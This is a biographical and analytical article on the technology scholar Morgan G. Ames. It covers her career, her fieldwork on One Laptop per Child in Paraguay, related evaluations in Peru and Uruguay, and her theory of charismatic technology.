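# Morgan G. Ames: Career, Research and Views on Technology

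## Education, posts and honours

Morgan G. Ames is a scholar of technology and culture at the University of California, Berkeley, where she teaches in the School of Information and helps to run a research centre on science and society. She studies what people in the technology world believe about computers, and what happens when they build those beliefs into products that other people have to use. She is best known for *The Charisma Machine* (2019), a history and field study of One Laptop per Child (OLPC), a nonprofit project to give children in poor countries their own cheap laptops. The book introduced many readers to the term "charismatic technology", which Ames uses for a technology whose power over people comes from what it promises to do, and persists even when it does not deliver. *Selling a Charismatic Technology*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, traced the term to Max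 Weber's sociology of religion and authority. Ethan Zuckerman, then director of the Center for Civic Media at MIT, the university where OLPC began, predicted in a promotional endorsement for the publisher that the idea would influence technology scholars.

### One Laptop per Child

Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, presented the project in 2005 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. A typical laptop then cost well over $1,000, and Negroponte proposed to make one for $100. Seymour Papert, a colleague at the Media Lab, supplied the educational theory, constructionism, which holds that children learn best by making things, above all with computers. Mary Lou Jepsen, a display specialist, led the technical design. AMD, eBay and News Corporation were among the companies that funded the project, and the Taiwanese manufacturer Quanta built the machine, a small green-and-white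 laptop called the XO.

One Laptop per Child (OLPC) missed its targets for price and volume. Young (2019), in *What Happened to the '$100 Laptop'?*, put the cost at about $130 a machine, while press reports in 2010 and 2011 put it above $200. Negroponte had talked of hundreds of millions of laptops. Ames told Young that the total was just under 3 million, most of them in Latin America, with Uruguay and Peru taking almost three-quarters between them. At a United Nations summit in Tunisia in November 2005, several African representatives objected that the project had its priorities wrong, and one said that clean water and schools mattered more. OLPC's annual budget later fell from $12 million to $5 million, and in January 2009 the organisation cut about half of its paid staff. After disappointing sales, it closed its hardware operation in 2014. A successor company, OLPC, Inc., still exists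 but no longer designs or makes laptops.

### The fields Ames works in

Ames's training and publications span human-computer interaction (HCI) and science and technology studies (STS). HCI is the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. Its researchers publish mainly at conferences such as CHI and CSCW, where a full paper counts for about as much as a journal article does in other fields. STS is the study of how science and technology shape society and are shaped by it. In *Interview with Morgan G. Ames on 'The Charisma Machine'* (2019), on Henry Jenkins's blog, Ames drew from STS the lessons that machines can acquire meanings and have effects their designers never intended, and that authority comes from social choices and technical constraints and is not natural or divine.

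Ames's main method is ethnography, in which a researcher observes people in their own setting for a long time and usually interviews them. In *Research*, she combines it with archival work and, where useful, surveys or technical analysis.

### Berkeley, 1999–2006

According to the list of classes that Ames gives in *Teaching*, she began at Berkeley in autumn 1999 with physics and took her first programming course a year later. By 2003 she was studying compilers, operating systems and algorithms, alongside courses on the social implications of computing and on information technology for developing regions. Her undergraduate classes ended in spring 2004, and her degree was a B.A. in computer science. In a 2021 interview, CITRIS's *Morgan Ames on the Life, Death, and Legacy*, she recalled choosing computer science largely because she wanted to make the world better. Several experiences along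 the way disillusioned her, and she went to graduate school to study "why the technology world believes what it believes".

Her first research was conventional engineering. Between 2001 and 2003 she worked on ambient displays, devices that continuously present small amounts of information in the background of a room, often from inside an artwork or everyday object. The Berkeley group designed and evaluated displays meant to show how residents viewed their city's health. In 2003 she joined a project with the University of Washington on usability studies, in which researchers watch people use software and note where they get stuck. The researchers wanted to know whether a remote study gives the same results as one run in the same room and, if not, what is lost.

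Ames was a master's student at Berkeley from autumn 2004 to spring 2006. There she studied how people used cameraphones, before the iPhone existed, with Nancy Van House, Marc Davis and others. She also continued to build things, and published two short papers with Lilia Manguy on PhotoArcs, a tool for turning photographs into stories. Her thesis was titled "The Social Life of Snapshots", and her *Publications* page dates it to 2006. Her M.S. in information science involved a good deal of training in qualitative methods, including a course in ethnographic practice.

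### Three studies of people and their devices

Ames moved to Stanford in autumn 2006 for a doctorate in communication, with a minor in anthropology. The following April, at CHI 2007, she and Mor Naaman presented "Why We Tag". People had mostly declined to label their photographs, although labels make pictures much easier to find again, yet users of Flickr, a photo-sharing website, were labelling theirs in large numbers. To find out why, Ames and Naaman interviewed people who used Flickr with ZoneTag, a cameraphone program that uploaded pictures to the site and suggested labels (tags) right after each shot. They found that people tagged for several reasons at once, and sorted the reasons by who a tag was for and what it was meant to do. A later survey, *Why Do People Tag?*, lays out the scheme roughly as follows.

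| Audience for the tag | To organise | To communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself | Find the picture again later | Record who is in it or where it was taken |
| Family and friends | Help them find the picture | Add context, nicknames and inside jokes |
| The Flickr public | Help strangers find the picture | Show off one's skill and win a reputation |

The same survey tested the scheme quantitatively. Its researchers invited 1,467 Flickr users, got 251 valid responses, and compared each person's stated motives with the number of distinct tags on their account. People who tagged for themselves or for the public, two of the three audiences Ames and Naaman had found in interviews, used more tags. Tagging for the third audience, family and friends, made no significant difference, perhaps because a caption or an email works just as well. The number of contacts a user had on the site predicted tagging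 better than the individual motives did. These are correlations from a single website, and only people who already tagged took part, so the survey cannot explain why others never start.

In her list of publications, Ames calls the paper the most cited of CHI 2007. In her biography, she calls it one of the most cited, which is the safer claim.

In autumn 2008 she took leave from Stanford to work at Nokia's research arm. Over the next few years she published several papers on family communication with Janet Go, Joseph Kaye, Mirjana Spasojevic and others. The best known is "Making Love in the Network Closet", from CSCW 2010, on video calls between relatives. The four researchers asked what families got out of the calls and what they had to do at home to make a call go smoothly. Besides getting the connection to work, someone had to coordinate the call, manage people's behaviour and how they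 came across on screen, and provide "scaffolding", a term from child psychology for help that lets a child do what it could not yet manage alone. Families put up with this work because the calls let them act as a family and confirm what they valued, which is what the title's "making love" refers to. Very little of the work happens in the software, so a test of the software alone would have missed most of it.

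Ames was the sole author of *Managing Mobile Multitasking* (2013), a CSCW paper about iPhone use on Stanford's campus. She groups it with the videochat paper under a project on "countercultures" of technology use. The project's premise is that research on technology focuses overwhelmingly on people who use it, and so overlooks the limits people set, what they refuse and those who are left out. Its themes include multitasking and resistance to technology.

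The campus study probably grew out of a class. In Salon's *What students can teach us about iPhones* (2010), the teacher of Stanford's graduate course in anthropological research methods describes how the students studied iPhone owners on campus while the registrar was considering giving a phone to every entering student. Ames took a course of that name in spring 2009. Poynter (2010) reported the class's results: 69 per cent of owners said they were more likely to forget their wallet than their phone, 75 per cent had fallen asleep with it in the bed, and 24 per cent felt it was part of them. These figures come from the class rather than from Ames's paper, but they give an idea of the attachment she was writing about.

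Over ten years, Ames's research questions gradually moved far from the devices themselves. In 2003 she was studying whether two ways of testing software agree, and by 2010 she was asking what a video call means to a grandparent, though her tagging and videochat papers both still end with advice to designers. Her 2010 doctoral examination paper moved towards studying designers' own beliefs by comparing three academic approaches to how values and politics get into technical systems. Ames now describes her subject as how people's ideas about what a technology can do, and who its proper users are, get built into hardware, software and teaching methods.

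To prepare for her research on One Laptop per Child (OLPC), Ames took seven Spanish courses between winter 2009 and spring 2010 and attended Stanford's ethnography workshop for five terms. She then took leave in 2010–11 for fieldwork in Paraguay. Her dissertation, "From MIT to Paraguay", followed in 2013.

### Posts since the doctorate

Ames then became a postdoctoral researcher at the Intel Science and Technology Center for Social Computing at the University of California, Irvine. The centre was one of several that Intel funded at universities in the 2010s, and its researchers treated computing as a social and cultural matter as much as a technical one. Intel had itself briefly been a member of OLPC in 2007, but left in January 2008 after Negroponte asked it to stop selling its own cheap classroom laptop below cost. At Irvine, Ames worked with the computer scientist Paul Dourish, and they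 published on people who do not use technology and on gender in computing culture. *Charismatic Technology*, the August 2015 paper that set out her theory, still lists Irvine as her affiliation.

By February 2016 she was back at Berkeley. Connected Learning Alliance's *Morgan G. Ames*, a biography accompanying an article from that month, lists her as a postdoctoral scholar at the Center for Science, Technology, Medicine and Society (CSTMS) and a fellow of another Berkeley centre, on technology policy. She therefore moved between the summer of 2015 and the following winter. CSTMS does research, teaching and public events on the history and consequences of science, medicine and new technology. According to the University of California, Berkeley's *Science and Technology Studies* (2022), it also offers a "designated emphasis" in STS, which doctoral students can add to a degree in another subject.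 Ames now administers the designated emphasis.

She has taught in the School of Information's online master's programme in data science since autumn 2017. Her titles have changed every few years since then, and the dates below are when she held a title, not when she was appointed to it. In November 2019 Young introduced her as interim associate director of research at CSTMS. By 2021 she was no longer interim, and CITRIS also listed her as assistant adjunct professor at the School of Information. The author note for *Algorithmic Modernity*, a 2023 volume she edited with the historian Massimo Mazzotti, lists her as assistant professor of practice. In 2026 she is associate professor of practice and still associate director of research at CSTMS.

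American universities generally use "professor of practice" for teachers they hire for professional experience and classroom skill, usually on renewable contracts outside the tenure track, the route to a permanent post. According to her biography, Ames's position means she cannot take on PhD students herself, but she sits on doctoral committees across Berkeley and advises students on qualitative methods. She therefore has no doctoral group of her own to continue her work, as a tenured professor might, and many of her recent papers are collaborations with students and colleagues.

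She lists Google, Intel, Nokia and Yahoo as past employers in the same biography. Only the Nokia leave has a firm date. She probably worked at Yahoo around 2006, since Yahoo owned Flickr and its Berkeley laboratory had built ZoneTag. She has also held leadership roles at CHI, CSCW and FAccT (a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing), and in SIGCIS, a group of historians of computing.

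### Honours

Ames's early prizes came from HCI. Her videochat paper won a "Best of CSCW" award at CSCW 2010, which accepted 20 per cent of submissions. By her figures, the award put the paper in the top 1.7 per cent. She won again in 2017 with Jenna Burrell, for a study of children playing Minecraft. Stanford gave her dissertation its Nathan Maccoby award.

The prizes for *The Charisma Machine* came mainly from information science and the history of technology. The Sally Hacker Prize is the most telling, because the Society for the History of Technology reserves it for books that reach readers outside the academy. *Utopianism and technology with Morgan Ames* (2021), a podcast from the IIT Institute of Design, identifies her as that year's Latham fellow.

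| Year | Honour | Awarding body | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Best of CSCW | CSCW conference | Family videochat paper |
| 2013 | Best of CSCW, nominee | CSCW conference | iPhone paper |
| 2013 (date of the dissertation) | Nathan Maccoby Outstanding Dissertation Award | Stanford University | "From MIT to Paraguay" |
| 2017 | Best of CSCW | CSCW conference | Minecraft paper, with Jenna Burrell |
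| 2020 | Best Information Science Book | Association for Information Science and Technology | *The Charisma Machine* |
| 2020 | Sally Hacker Prize | Society for the History of Technology | *The Charisma Machine* |
| 2020 | Book Award, runner-up | Association for the Rhetoric of Science, Technology, and Medicine | *The Charisma Machine* |
| 2021 | Computer History Museum Prize | SIGCIS | *The Charisma Machine* |

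## The study of laptops in Paraguay and what it found

Ames was already a public critic of OLPC while collecting her evidence in Paraguay. In late 2010 she and Mark Warschauer, a professor of education at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Can One Laptop per Child Save the World's Poor?* that the poorest countries could not afford a laptop for every child and would do better to build schools, train teachers and buy books. They relied mostly on other people's evaluations, but the article also included some of the first observations from Paraguay.

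Part of their argument was about cost. The XO cost about $188 in bulk, and one estimate that included networks and other expenses came to about $75 per child per year. Rwanda, which had joined OLPC, was spending about $109 per pupil per year on all of primary education. Deworming in Kenya cost 50 cents per pupil per year and raised school participation by 14 per cent. A donor choosing between these would want some evidence about laptops, but Negroponte rejected pilot projects and control groups. He compared the laptop to electricity, which nobody would think of testing that way, and so assumed the benefit that a trial would have to establish.

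Warschauer and Ames also disagreed with OLPC about support. In most earlier school laptop programmes, including a well-regarded one in Maine, the school owned the machines and planned training, repairs and lessons around them. OLPC insisted that the children own them, and its leaders expected children to teach themselves and each other. Warschauer and Ames thought this would widen the gap between richer and poorer pupils, because children who read well and have a parent to ask gain more from free exploration than children without those advantages.

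### Birmingham, Alabama

Birmingham handed out laptops with almost no support. Its mayor, Larry Langford, pushed the school district into giving about 15,000 XOs to all children in the first five grades after a pilot of less than six weeks in one school. Teachers got two hours of paid training. The city didn't pay for internet access in elementary classrooms, and nobody there had help with repairs.

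Warschauer, the sociologist Shelia Cotten and Ames published their study of the programme in 2011. They surveyed pupils before and after they received laptops, spent 25 hours observing classes, interviewed 30 teachers, pupils and staff, and compared Birmingham with laptop programmes in Colorado and California. According to a summary on OLPC's own wiki, 20.4 per cent of pupils never used the XO at school, 59.9 per cent used it a little, and 19.7 per cent used it often. Pupils in the other two places averaged around two hours a day. When the researchers visited one Birmingham school after nineteen months, only 40.3 per cent of the pupils had a working XO with them. Pupils also reported doing less homework and research on computers than before they got the laptops, and spending much more time in chat rooms. The city council then cut the programme's funding.

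A before-and-after survey cannot separate the effects of the laptops from those of everything else that changes as children grow older, including their use of chat rooms. Readers commenting on OLPC News' *Learning how NOT to run a successful project from OLPC in Birmingham* raised other doubts, and Warschauer conceded several. Most of the children could already use a computer outside school, findings from an American city could not be generalised to rural Peru, and Warschauer could not tell which of the missing pieces had mattered most. Cotten, Hale and colleagues (2011) gave a partial answer in *Using affordable technology to decrease digital inequality*. They found from the Birmingham survey that how much teachers used the XO in class was a main factor in how often pupils used it.

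So a defender of OLPC could reasonably say that Birmingham had run the project badly. Paraguay was a better test of whether a well-run project would do better.

### A favourable place to look

Paraguay Educa, a nongovernmental organisation founded in 2008, gave out its first XO laptops in 2009 in and around the small city of Caacupé. According to EduTechDebate, a website on technology in schools, about 4,000 children had one in 2010 and another 5,000 were due to get one within months, enough to cover every primary pupil in the city. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Incorporating Computers "OLPC" in the Community School Caacupé* puts the cost of the project the bank backed there at about $1.39 million, of which the bank gave $300,000.

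Ames observed for seven months, mostly in 2010, and returned in 2013. She conducted 154 interviews and analysed test scores and the project's logs of broken machines. *From MIT to Paraguay* (Ames, 2013) gives figures of 9,000 laptops and six months of fieldwork, while the book gives 10,000 laptops and seven months. Perhaps the later totals include the last deliveries and the return visit.

Paraguay Educa continued to support schools after handing out laptops, contrary to the advice it had received. It installed wall outlets, long-range wireless towers and Wi-Fi repeaters in the schools. It hired teacher trainers for every school, with fifteen for ten schools at the time of the 2010 article, and a repair team that visited each school weekly. When OLPC failed to supply spare parts, Paraguay Educa bought them from Uruguay. In the 2021 interview with CITRIS, Ames recalled that people across the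 OLPC community held the project up as a great success, although it had only a tiny share of the world's XOs.

Ames's results carry more weight than their scale would suggest, because Caacupé was a likely place for teachers and children to take to the XO, and nobody could blame a disappointing result on the neglect that Birmingham's teachers had experienced. The conditions were favourable only by the standards of OLPC projects, though. Paraguay had under-invested in its schools for decades, and even after the upgrades a classroom had a single socket for charging laptops.

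### In class and after school

Most teachers soon gave up on the laptops. A laptop lesson required nearly every child to have a working, charged machine with the right program, but on an ordinary day many children had forgotten the laptop, forgotten to charge it or uninstalled the software. They had probably made room for songs and videos, since the XO stored only one gigabyte. Batteries that were full at the start of class ran out halfway through, and the whole school shared one slow internet connection. The few teachers who persisted designed lessons that children could do either on a laptop or in a notebook, which meant losing most of what the laptop was supposed to add.

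Warschauer and Ames reported in 2010 that classroom use of the laptops had risen significantly since the trainers started work, and Ames repeated the point in the Connected Learning Alliance's *Children and Computers in Paraguay* (2013). But the trainers' help was evidently not enough to keep most teachers using the laptops.

OLPC's leaders could dismiss this because they had always expected the important learning to happen outside lessons, as children followed their own interests. Ames therefore looked closely at free time. The shares in the table below come from her page about the book. The right-hand column applies them to 10,000 laptops as an illustration, though for part of 2010 the real number was nearer 4,000.

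| What happened to the laptop | Share of pupils | Out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly used: too broken to work | 15% | 1,500 |
| Hardly used: child uninterested or frustrated | about half | about 5,000 |
| Used, mainly for games, music and video | about a third | about 3,300 |

The XO was a poor media player, but the pupils in the last row found ways around its limits, taught them to each other, and passed files between machines. Ames found that hardly any of the children cared about OLPC's vision, although critics who called the project cultural imperialism had expected the laptop to impose its makers' interests on them. But companies such as Nickelodeon and Nestlé were eager to advertise to children on the laptops, so the children's choices were not entirely their own. *Learning consumption* (Ames, 2016) also examines how people in the project came to count this leisure use as "learning".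 Anyone evaluating such a project by asking participants whether the children are learning would need to take this into account.

Breakage surprised Paraguay Educa more than anything else. Early on, many people involved had worried about theft and a black market in laptops, but neither materialised. Ames said on Henry Jenkins's blog that just over a year after the hand-out, 15 per cent of the laptops no longer worked and at least another 15 per cent had missing keys, dead pixels or similar damage. OLPC had shipped 1 per cent extra as spares, so for every 10,000 laptops there were 100 spares to replace 1,500 dead ones. A new screen cost $65 in Paraguay, where families usually had to pay for repairs themselves, and many could not afford to.

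Three years later, well over half of the laptops were unusable and hardly anyone used the rest. This figure is less certain than the earlier ones because, in the interview on Jenkins's blog, Ames attributed it to one participant, who estimated that 40 per cent still worked, counting generously. The project declined because the donors who had been keen to pay for new laptops would not pay to maintain them or to keep training teachers, and Paraguay Educa could find nobody else who would.

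### The children who took to it

OLPC's fallback argument was that even if most children ignored the laptop, it might inspire a few to change their region or country. Ames looked for children it had inspired and found a handful. Some had become good at Scratch or eToys, two XO programs for making games and animations, and others kept photo blogs. The most enthusiastic called themselves "scratcheros", after Scratch, and other children came to them for help.

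When Ames visited their homes, she found that each of them had a mother, aunt or other relative who encouraged them to do more than play. These relatives often knew little about computers but were good at judging what was educational. Many of the families also already owned a computer, which was rare in Paraguay. Ames takes this as evidence that learning depends on other people. It does count against the idea that the laptop alone was enough, but it is weaker evidence that encouragement produces young programmers, because showing that would require knowing how many equally encouraged children never got interested.

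By 2013 some of the group belonged to a Saturday programming club that Paraguay Educa ran. They had also run into obstacles that the laptops could not remove, because nearly all programming languages and much of the internet are in English, and a provincial town offered few opportunities to take computing further. Ames concluded that the project had enriched their lives but not transformed them.

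These children also help to explain the project's reputation. Ames describes how Paraguay Educa and the local schools arranged to show success when one of OLPC's founding members visited in 2010. A visitor who saw only the best examples would have had little reason to think that two-thirds of the laptops were barely used.

### Would it look the same elsewhere?

A study like this is good at explaining why something happened. Ames could watch a lesson collapse because laptops weren't charged, which a survey would probably record as "low use". It is much less useful for measuring how much laptops change what children learn. Ames analysed test scores, but her study was not an experiment, and scores alone are not enough to separate the effect of the laptops from that of the trainers, the new internet connections or the families. One project also cannot show how common its problems are.

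Much of the missing evidence comes from Peru, where the government gave out XOs in a way that allowed researchers to run randomised trials, with schools chosen by chance. The first trial found no effect on school performance or enrolment after 15 months. The researchers reported on EduTechDebate that reading habits did not change either, even though the laptops came with about 200 books and only 26 per cent of children in the comparison schools had more than five books at home.

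The long-run follow-up covers a separate set of 531 rural primary schools, of which 296 got laptops from 2009 and 235 did not. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) followed schools and pupils for ten years and found no significant effect on test results, on finishing primary or secondary school, or on going to university. The estimates are fairly precise, and the working paper, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), could rule out an average gain in second-grade mathematics of more than 0.05 standard deviations. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Some comparison schools also received XOs from 2011, which could hide a benefit, but the results were the same for the earlier years, when the gap in access was wider.

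The results hint at harm, though less strongly in the later version. The working paper found that fewer pupils finished primary and secondary school on time, by 2.2 and 3.1 percentage points respectively. The latest summary, in *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026), still reports a drop of 2.1 points for primary school but treats it as too imprecise to rule out no effect. The finding that the share of pupils moving up a grade each year fell by one percentage point has held up better.

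The same researchers surveyed 140 of the schools in 2013 to find out why nothing had improved, and their findings seem similar to those from Caacupé. More teachers had received training, but their computer skills were no better, and classroom use had risen only slightly. The share of pupils who had used an XO at home the day before was 20 percentage points higher than in the comparison schools. The pupils had become much better at using an XO, but no better at using the internet or at tests of reasoning.

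Peru's laptops had no internet connection, however, and pupils could not install video games, so the downloaded entertainment that Ames saw in Paraguay cannot explain the lack of gains in Peru. Peru's schools also had no equivalent of Paraguay Educa's resident trainers and weekly repairs. The trial therefore rules out any sizeable benefit from the programme as Peru ran it, but it did not test a well-supported version. Cueto and colleagues cite a more encouraging study from Peru, which was not randomised. In it, Lakdawala and colleagues found that test scores rose slightly after schools were connected to the internet, and that the gain grew to between 0.06 and 0.11 standard deviations after five years.

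Uruguay's laptop programme is a good test of whether more money would have solved the problems in Caacupé. The state paid for a laptop for every primary pupil, repaired them free or at a subsidised price, accepted broken ones by post, and gave 98 per cent of the children with XOs internet access at school. By Ames's account, it is the only OLPC project still running. Even so, a 2010 count found 27.4 per cent of the laptops out of action, and only 21.5 per cent of teachers had pupils work on them individually every day or nearly every day. *Why online science education falls short*, a review, reports that evaluations of the programme found little or no effect on literacy, numeracy or attendance. A long-run study by Yanguas compared age groups with more and less exposure to the laptops and found no effect on finishing high school or entering higher education.

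Steady funding kept the laptops going without producing the learning that OLPC had promised. This fits Ames's account of the classroom better than it fits the idea that upkeep was the main problem. In a 2012 Americas Quarterly article, *The Digital Divide and Social Inclusion*, Warschauer estimated that a programme like Uruguay's cost $100 per child per year, including $47 for the laptop. At that rate, a project with 10,000 children would need about $530,000 a year for everything except the laptops, which helps explain why a small charity could not raise the money.

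OLPC never answered these findings in any detail. *Assessment Overview of One Laptop per Child Projects* (Hirji, Barry and colleagues, 2010), written by the OLPC foundation's own staff and dated September 2010, said that the foundation was still waiting for in-depth long-term assessments from its partners. That autumn Walter Bender, formerly OLPC's head of software and content, came close to agreeing with the critics when he said that "building a learning environment is hard work" and that giving computers to children was not enough. In 2012 Negroponte was still writing that a connected laptop would help to eliminate poverty. The list of errata for Ames's book records one objection from Paraguay, by a member of the project team, which was about when a colleague had first heard of OLPC and not about the results.

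### Oakland

Ames applied these findings to Oakland, California, in *Laptops alone can't bridge the digital divide* (2021), an essay for MIT Technology Review. In May 2020, with schools shut by the pandemic, Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, gave the city's school district $10 million for 25,000 Chromebooks, and the mayor launched a $12.5 million campaign to close Oakland's digital divide "for good". Half of the district's children lacked the computer and connection they needed for lessons at home. Ames accepted that the help was necessary, but the press coverage reminded her of early reporting on OLPC.

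The parallel is limited, because in 2020 an Oakland pupil without a laptop could hardly attend school, whereas a child in Caacupé could put the XO away and use a notebook. Ames objected to treating the device as the whole solution. During the closures, parents had to take over teachers' work, and poorer children fell months behind even when they had laptops. She argued that if a city announces that every child now has the tools to learn, it becomes easy to blame the children who do not learn. She wanted a stronger social safety net, including secure housing and food as well as good teachers, though her fieldwork alone could not support such a broad demand.

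Based on her findings in Paraguay, Ames advises schools to budget for repairs, support and infrastructure from the start, because donors prefer to pay for new machines. She pointed to Los Angeles, where the school district gave out 43,261 iPads in 2013 with little long-term support, and they soon fell into disrepair. Oakland's organisers had at least talked of raising $4 million a year for maintenance and support, or roughly $138 for each of the 29,000 laptops they had distributed by July 2021. When the magazine asked the district about this, the superintendent's chief of staff said the project was still raising funds and "building a sustainability model".

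## The theory of charismatic technology

By 2015, ample evidence showed that the XO had not done what OLPC said it would, yet journalists still repeated the early claims, and major art museums had added the laptop to their collections. Ames's paper of that year, "Charismatic Technology", tries to explain this loyalty. *The Charisma Machine* (2019) adds the history behind it and the evidence from Paraguay.

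### From leaders to machines

Ames takes the idea of charisma from the German sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished three kinds of authority. Traditional authority rests on custom, legal-rational authority on rules and offices, and charismatic authority on followers' belief that a leader has extraordinary, even divine, powers. Because charisma depends so much on what followers believe, the concept can also be applied to machines. Other scholars had already extended it beyond people. Maria Stavrinaki had described a chair as a "charismatic object" for the Bauhaus, the German design school, and the anthropologist Anna Tsing had argued that the idea of globalisation had charisma for some academics, who treated it as inevitable.

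On Henry Jenkins's blog, Ames agreed that Negroponte's charisma was important for promoting the project, but said that people in many of the places that adopted it hardly knew of him. There, the XO laptop itself came to represent OLPC's ideas. Among contributors and others in the technology industry, just mentioning the laptop called up a joyful, technically deep experience that they wanted more children to have.

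Ames distinguishes the appeal of a technology's promise from fetishism, which in social theory means treating an object's physical form as the source of its power. A collector who loves an old camera for its brass and leather is close to fetishism, but someone could be devoted to the XO laptop without ever having held one.

Ames compares this kind of devotion to religious faith because it survives disappointment. It also makes change look easy and even inevitable. This outlook is close to technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change on its own. People who expect laptops to transform schools by themselves see little need to budget for years of training and repairs, and they find critics hard to understand.

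Ames argues that charismatic technologies are conservative. She means that they attract people by confirming what they already believe and letting them feel clever for backing the technology, rather than anything party-political. Drawing on the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, she calls such background beliefs an ideology, meaning norms so familiar that people take them for reality. Admirers can therefore call a technology revolutionary even though it leaves existing stereotypes and power relations unchanged.

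Ames also borrows from actor-network theory, an approach in STS that analyses people and things alike as "actors" that affect one another in a network. Researchers can use it to study "scripts", the assumptions designers build into a product about who will use it and how. Ames thinks the theory neglects the beliefs behind the network, especially those that never take material form. A researcher could use it to follow an XO from the factory to Caacupé and see where children lost interest, but would have more trouble explaining why a programmer in Boston kept volunteering.

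### The XO as an example

Many of the XO features that excited people never existed or did not work well. The table follows Ames's account in the 2015 paper.

| Feature | The attraction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hand crank | Power without a socket | Never existed in a working prototype; children charged their XOs from ordinary adapters |
| "View source" button | Children could look at the code behind a program | Often failed, and Ames never saw anyone use it in months of observation |
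| Mesh network | Laptops could connect to each other without an access point | Laptops ground to a halt when more than a few connected, and later software dropped the feature |
| Swivelling screen | The laptop could double as an e-book reader | The second most common part to break and the second most expensive to replace |
| Simple repairs | Users could maintain the machine themselves | Cost-cutting and compromises with manufacturers made this unattainable |
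| $100 price | Governments could buy one for every child | The lowest price was $188 |

At the Tunisian summit in 2005, Negroponte said that one minute of cranking would run the laptop for 40 minutes. The historian W. Patrick McCray, who reviewed the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, recounts that the crank's handle broke off when Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, tried it. The designers later added two antenna "ears", partly to replace the crank as a visual feature.

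None of this dampened enthusiasm much. Between 2005 and 2008, Google, Sun, Red Hat and other companies gave millions of dollars and hundreds of hours of programmers' time. People told stories of children teaching their parents to read, and of a family's XO screen that was the only light in their village, though nobody explained how the family recharged the laptop. Ames thinks these stories were quite likely apocryphal.

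Most ambitious hardware projects drop some features, so dropped features alone prove little. Supporting the theory requires evidence that people didn't adjust their beliefs. The crank is a good example, since journalists kept mentioning it long after anyone could check that the XO didn't have one. However, some of them may have copied older articles, which is hard to distinguish from devotion.

In the clearest case of people actively sustaining the belief, Paraguay Educa and the local schools put on a show of success in 2010 for a visitor whom McCray's review identifies as Walter Bender. According to Ames, the event hid the technical problems and the adult trainers who made the lessons possible. Bender, who spoke no Spanish, described the visit in a 2013 book as proof that the project was working.

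In her summary of the chapter, Ames treats such performances as more than deception, calling them "acts of devotion" that let people briefly share the belief that social change is easy. The danger is that everyone then treats the change as complete and goes home. Bender is an awkward example of blind faith, though, since he said that same autumn that handing out computers was not enough.

### Papert, the hackers and the boy they had in mind

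To find out why these promises appealed to so many programmers, Ames returned to Papert's ideas. Before joining MIT in the mid-1960s, Papert had spent five years in Geneva with the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children build their own knowledge by relating new things to what they already know. Papert's constructionism put more weight on the body, passion and physical objects. He wanted children to have "objects-to-think-with" that a small child could easily start using but never exhaust. His own had been gears, which he said he fell in love with as a toddler. He proposed the computer for other children, calling it "the Proteus of machines" after the Greek god who could take any shape.

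Papert put this into practice with Logo, the programming language he and three colleagues invented for children in 1966. A child types commands to a "turtle", a small robot or a triangle on the screen, telling it to go forward, turn or lower its pen. Four equal steps with a 90-degree turn after each make a square. Repeating a tiny step and a one-degree turn 360 times makes something very close to a circle. In both cases the turns add up to 360 degrees, and a child can discover why by walking the shape on the floor. When the drawing comes out wrong, the child looks for the error and fixes it. Papert called this "debugging" and thought it would teach children to see mistakes as a normal part of learning.

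In *Hackers, Computers, and Cooperation* (2018), Ames traces much of what is distinctive in constructionism to the hackers at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. At the time, "hacker" meant someone who programmed obsessively and playfully, often through the night. The journalist Steven Levy later summed up the hackers' outlook in six principles, including unlimited access to computers, mistrust of authority, and judging people by their programming rather than their degrees. Papert likewise wanted children to have free access to computers, and hoped that computers would help schools to "wither away". Papert himself made the connection, writing that it changed his life to realise that children might enjoy the same advantages as the hackers.

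The hackers seemed to enjoy being unusual, whereas Papert believed that nearly any child with early and unlimited access to computers would come to love programming. Ames's "technically precocious boy" already loves it, and is curious, rebellious and drawn to machines. On Henry Jenkins's blog, she describes the practical help such boys received and a century of messages that boys, particularly white and middle-class ones, belonged with machines. One of her examples is *The Boy Mechanic*, a 1913 book of 700 things for boys to do. She argues that OLPC's leaders still relied on this image of boys, although they spoke of both girls and boys.

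Many programmers told Ames that they had taught themselves to program, but she found that all of them had had help they often did not mention, such as a stable home, middle-class resources and, in many cases, a father who was a programmer or engineer. Many also admitted that they had been unusual, even among friends who had computers at home. When she raised this with friends of hers who had worked on OLPC, they often replied that the older machines had perhaps appealed to only some children, but that the XO would appeal to far more. The XO did not have that wider appeal in Caacupé, although a faster laptop might have done better.

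She calls designing from such memories "nostalgic design". OLPC's contributors compared the XO with the Commodores, Amigas and Apple IIs of their youth, and some of them used the comparison to defend its weak hardware. Those machines had captivated them without fancy graphics or much memory, so they argued that the XO didn't need them either. Weak hardware also saved electricity, which was sensible where power was scarce. But children in Paraguay wanted videos, music and games, which the XO handled badly. This is the book's most convincing link between the designers' beliefs and the project's problems, because it connects a particular design decision to difficulties Ames could watch children having.

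### The argument over Logo

Papert claimed that Logo would teach children how to learn as well as how to program. In the 2018 paper, Ames reviews studies that tested this claim. At Kent State University, nine six-year-olds who used Logo with researchers for six weeks improved in how they thought about their own thinking, compared with nine who had conventional computer lessons. In Edinburgh, Tim O'Shea and colleagues also saw good results when they worked with the children themselves, but the gains disappeared when a teacher took over. Roy Pea and colleagues found little or no difference between Logo users and other pupils in New York schools.

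Logo also had a troubled trial abroad. In 1982 Papert and Negroponte set up computer classrooms in Paris and in Dakar, Senegal. Papert left within a year, and the French government later closed the centre that ran them. OLPC nevertheless cited Dakar on its website as confirmation that children in poor, remote regions take to computers as naturally as children anywhere.

Papert dismissed the negative studies. In a 1987 essay he called the question "does Logo work?" technocentric, meaning that it focused on the technology and ignored other influences on a child's education. He had also suggested that the real effects of such experiences might appear only many years later. Both points are reasonable, but Ames replies that they do not address the Edinburgh result, which suggested that the adults present had made the difference. Papert himself had also claimed that computers would appeal to children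 everywhere.

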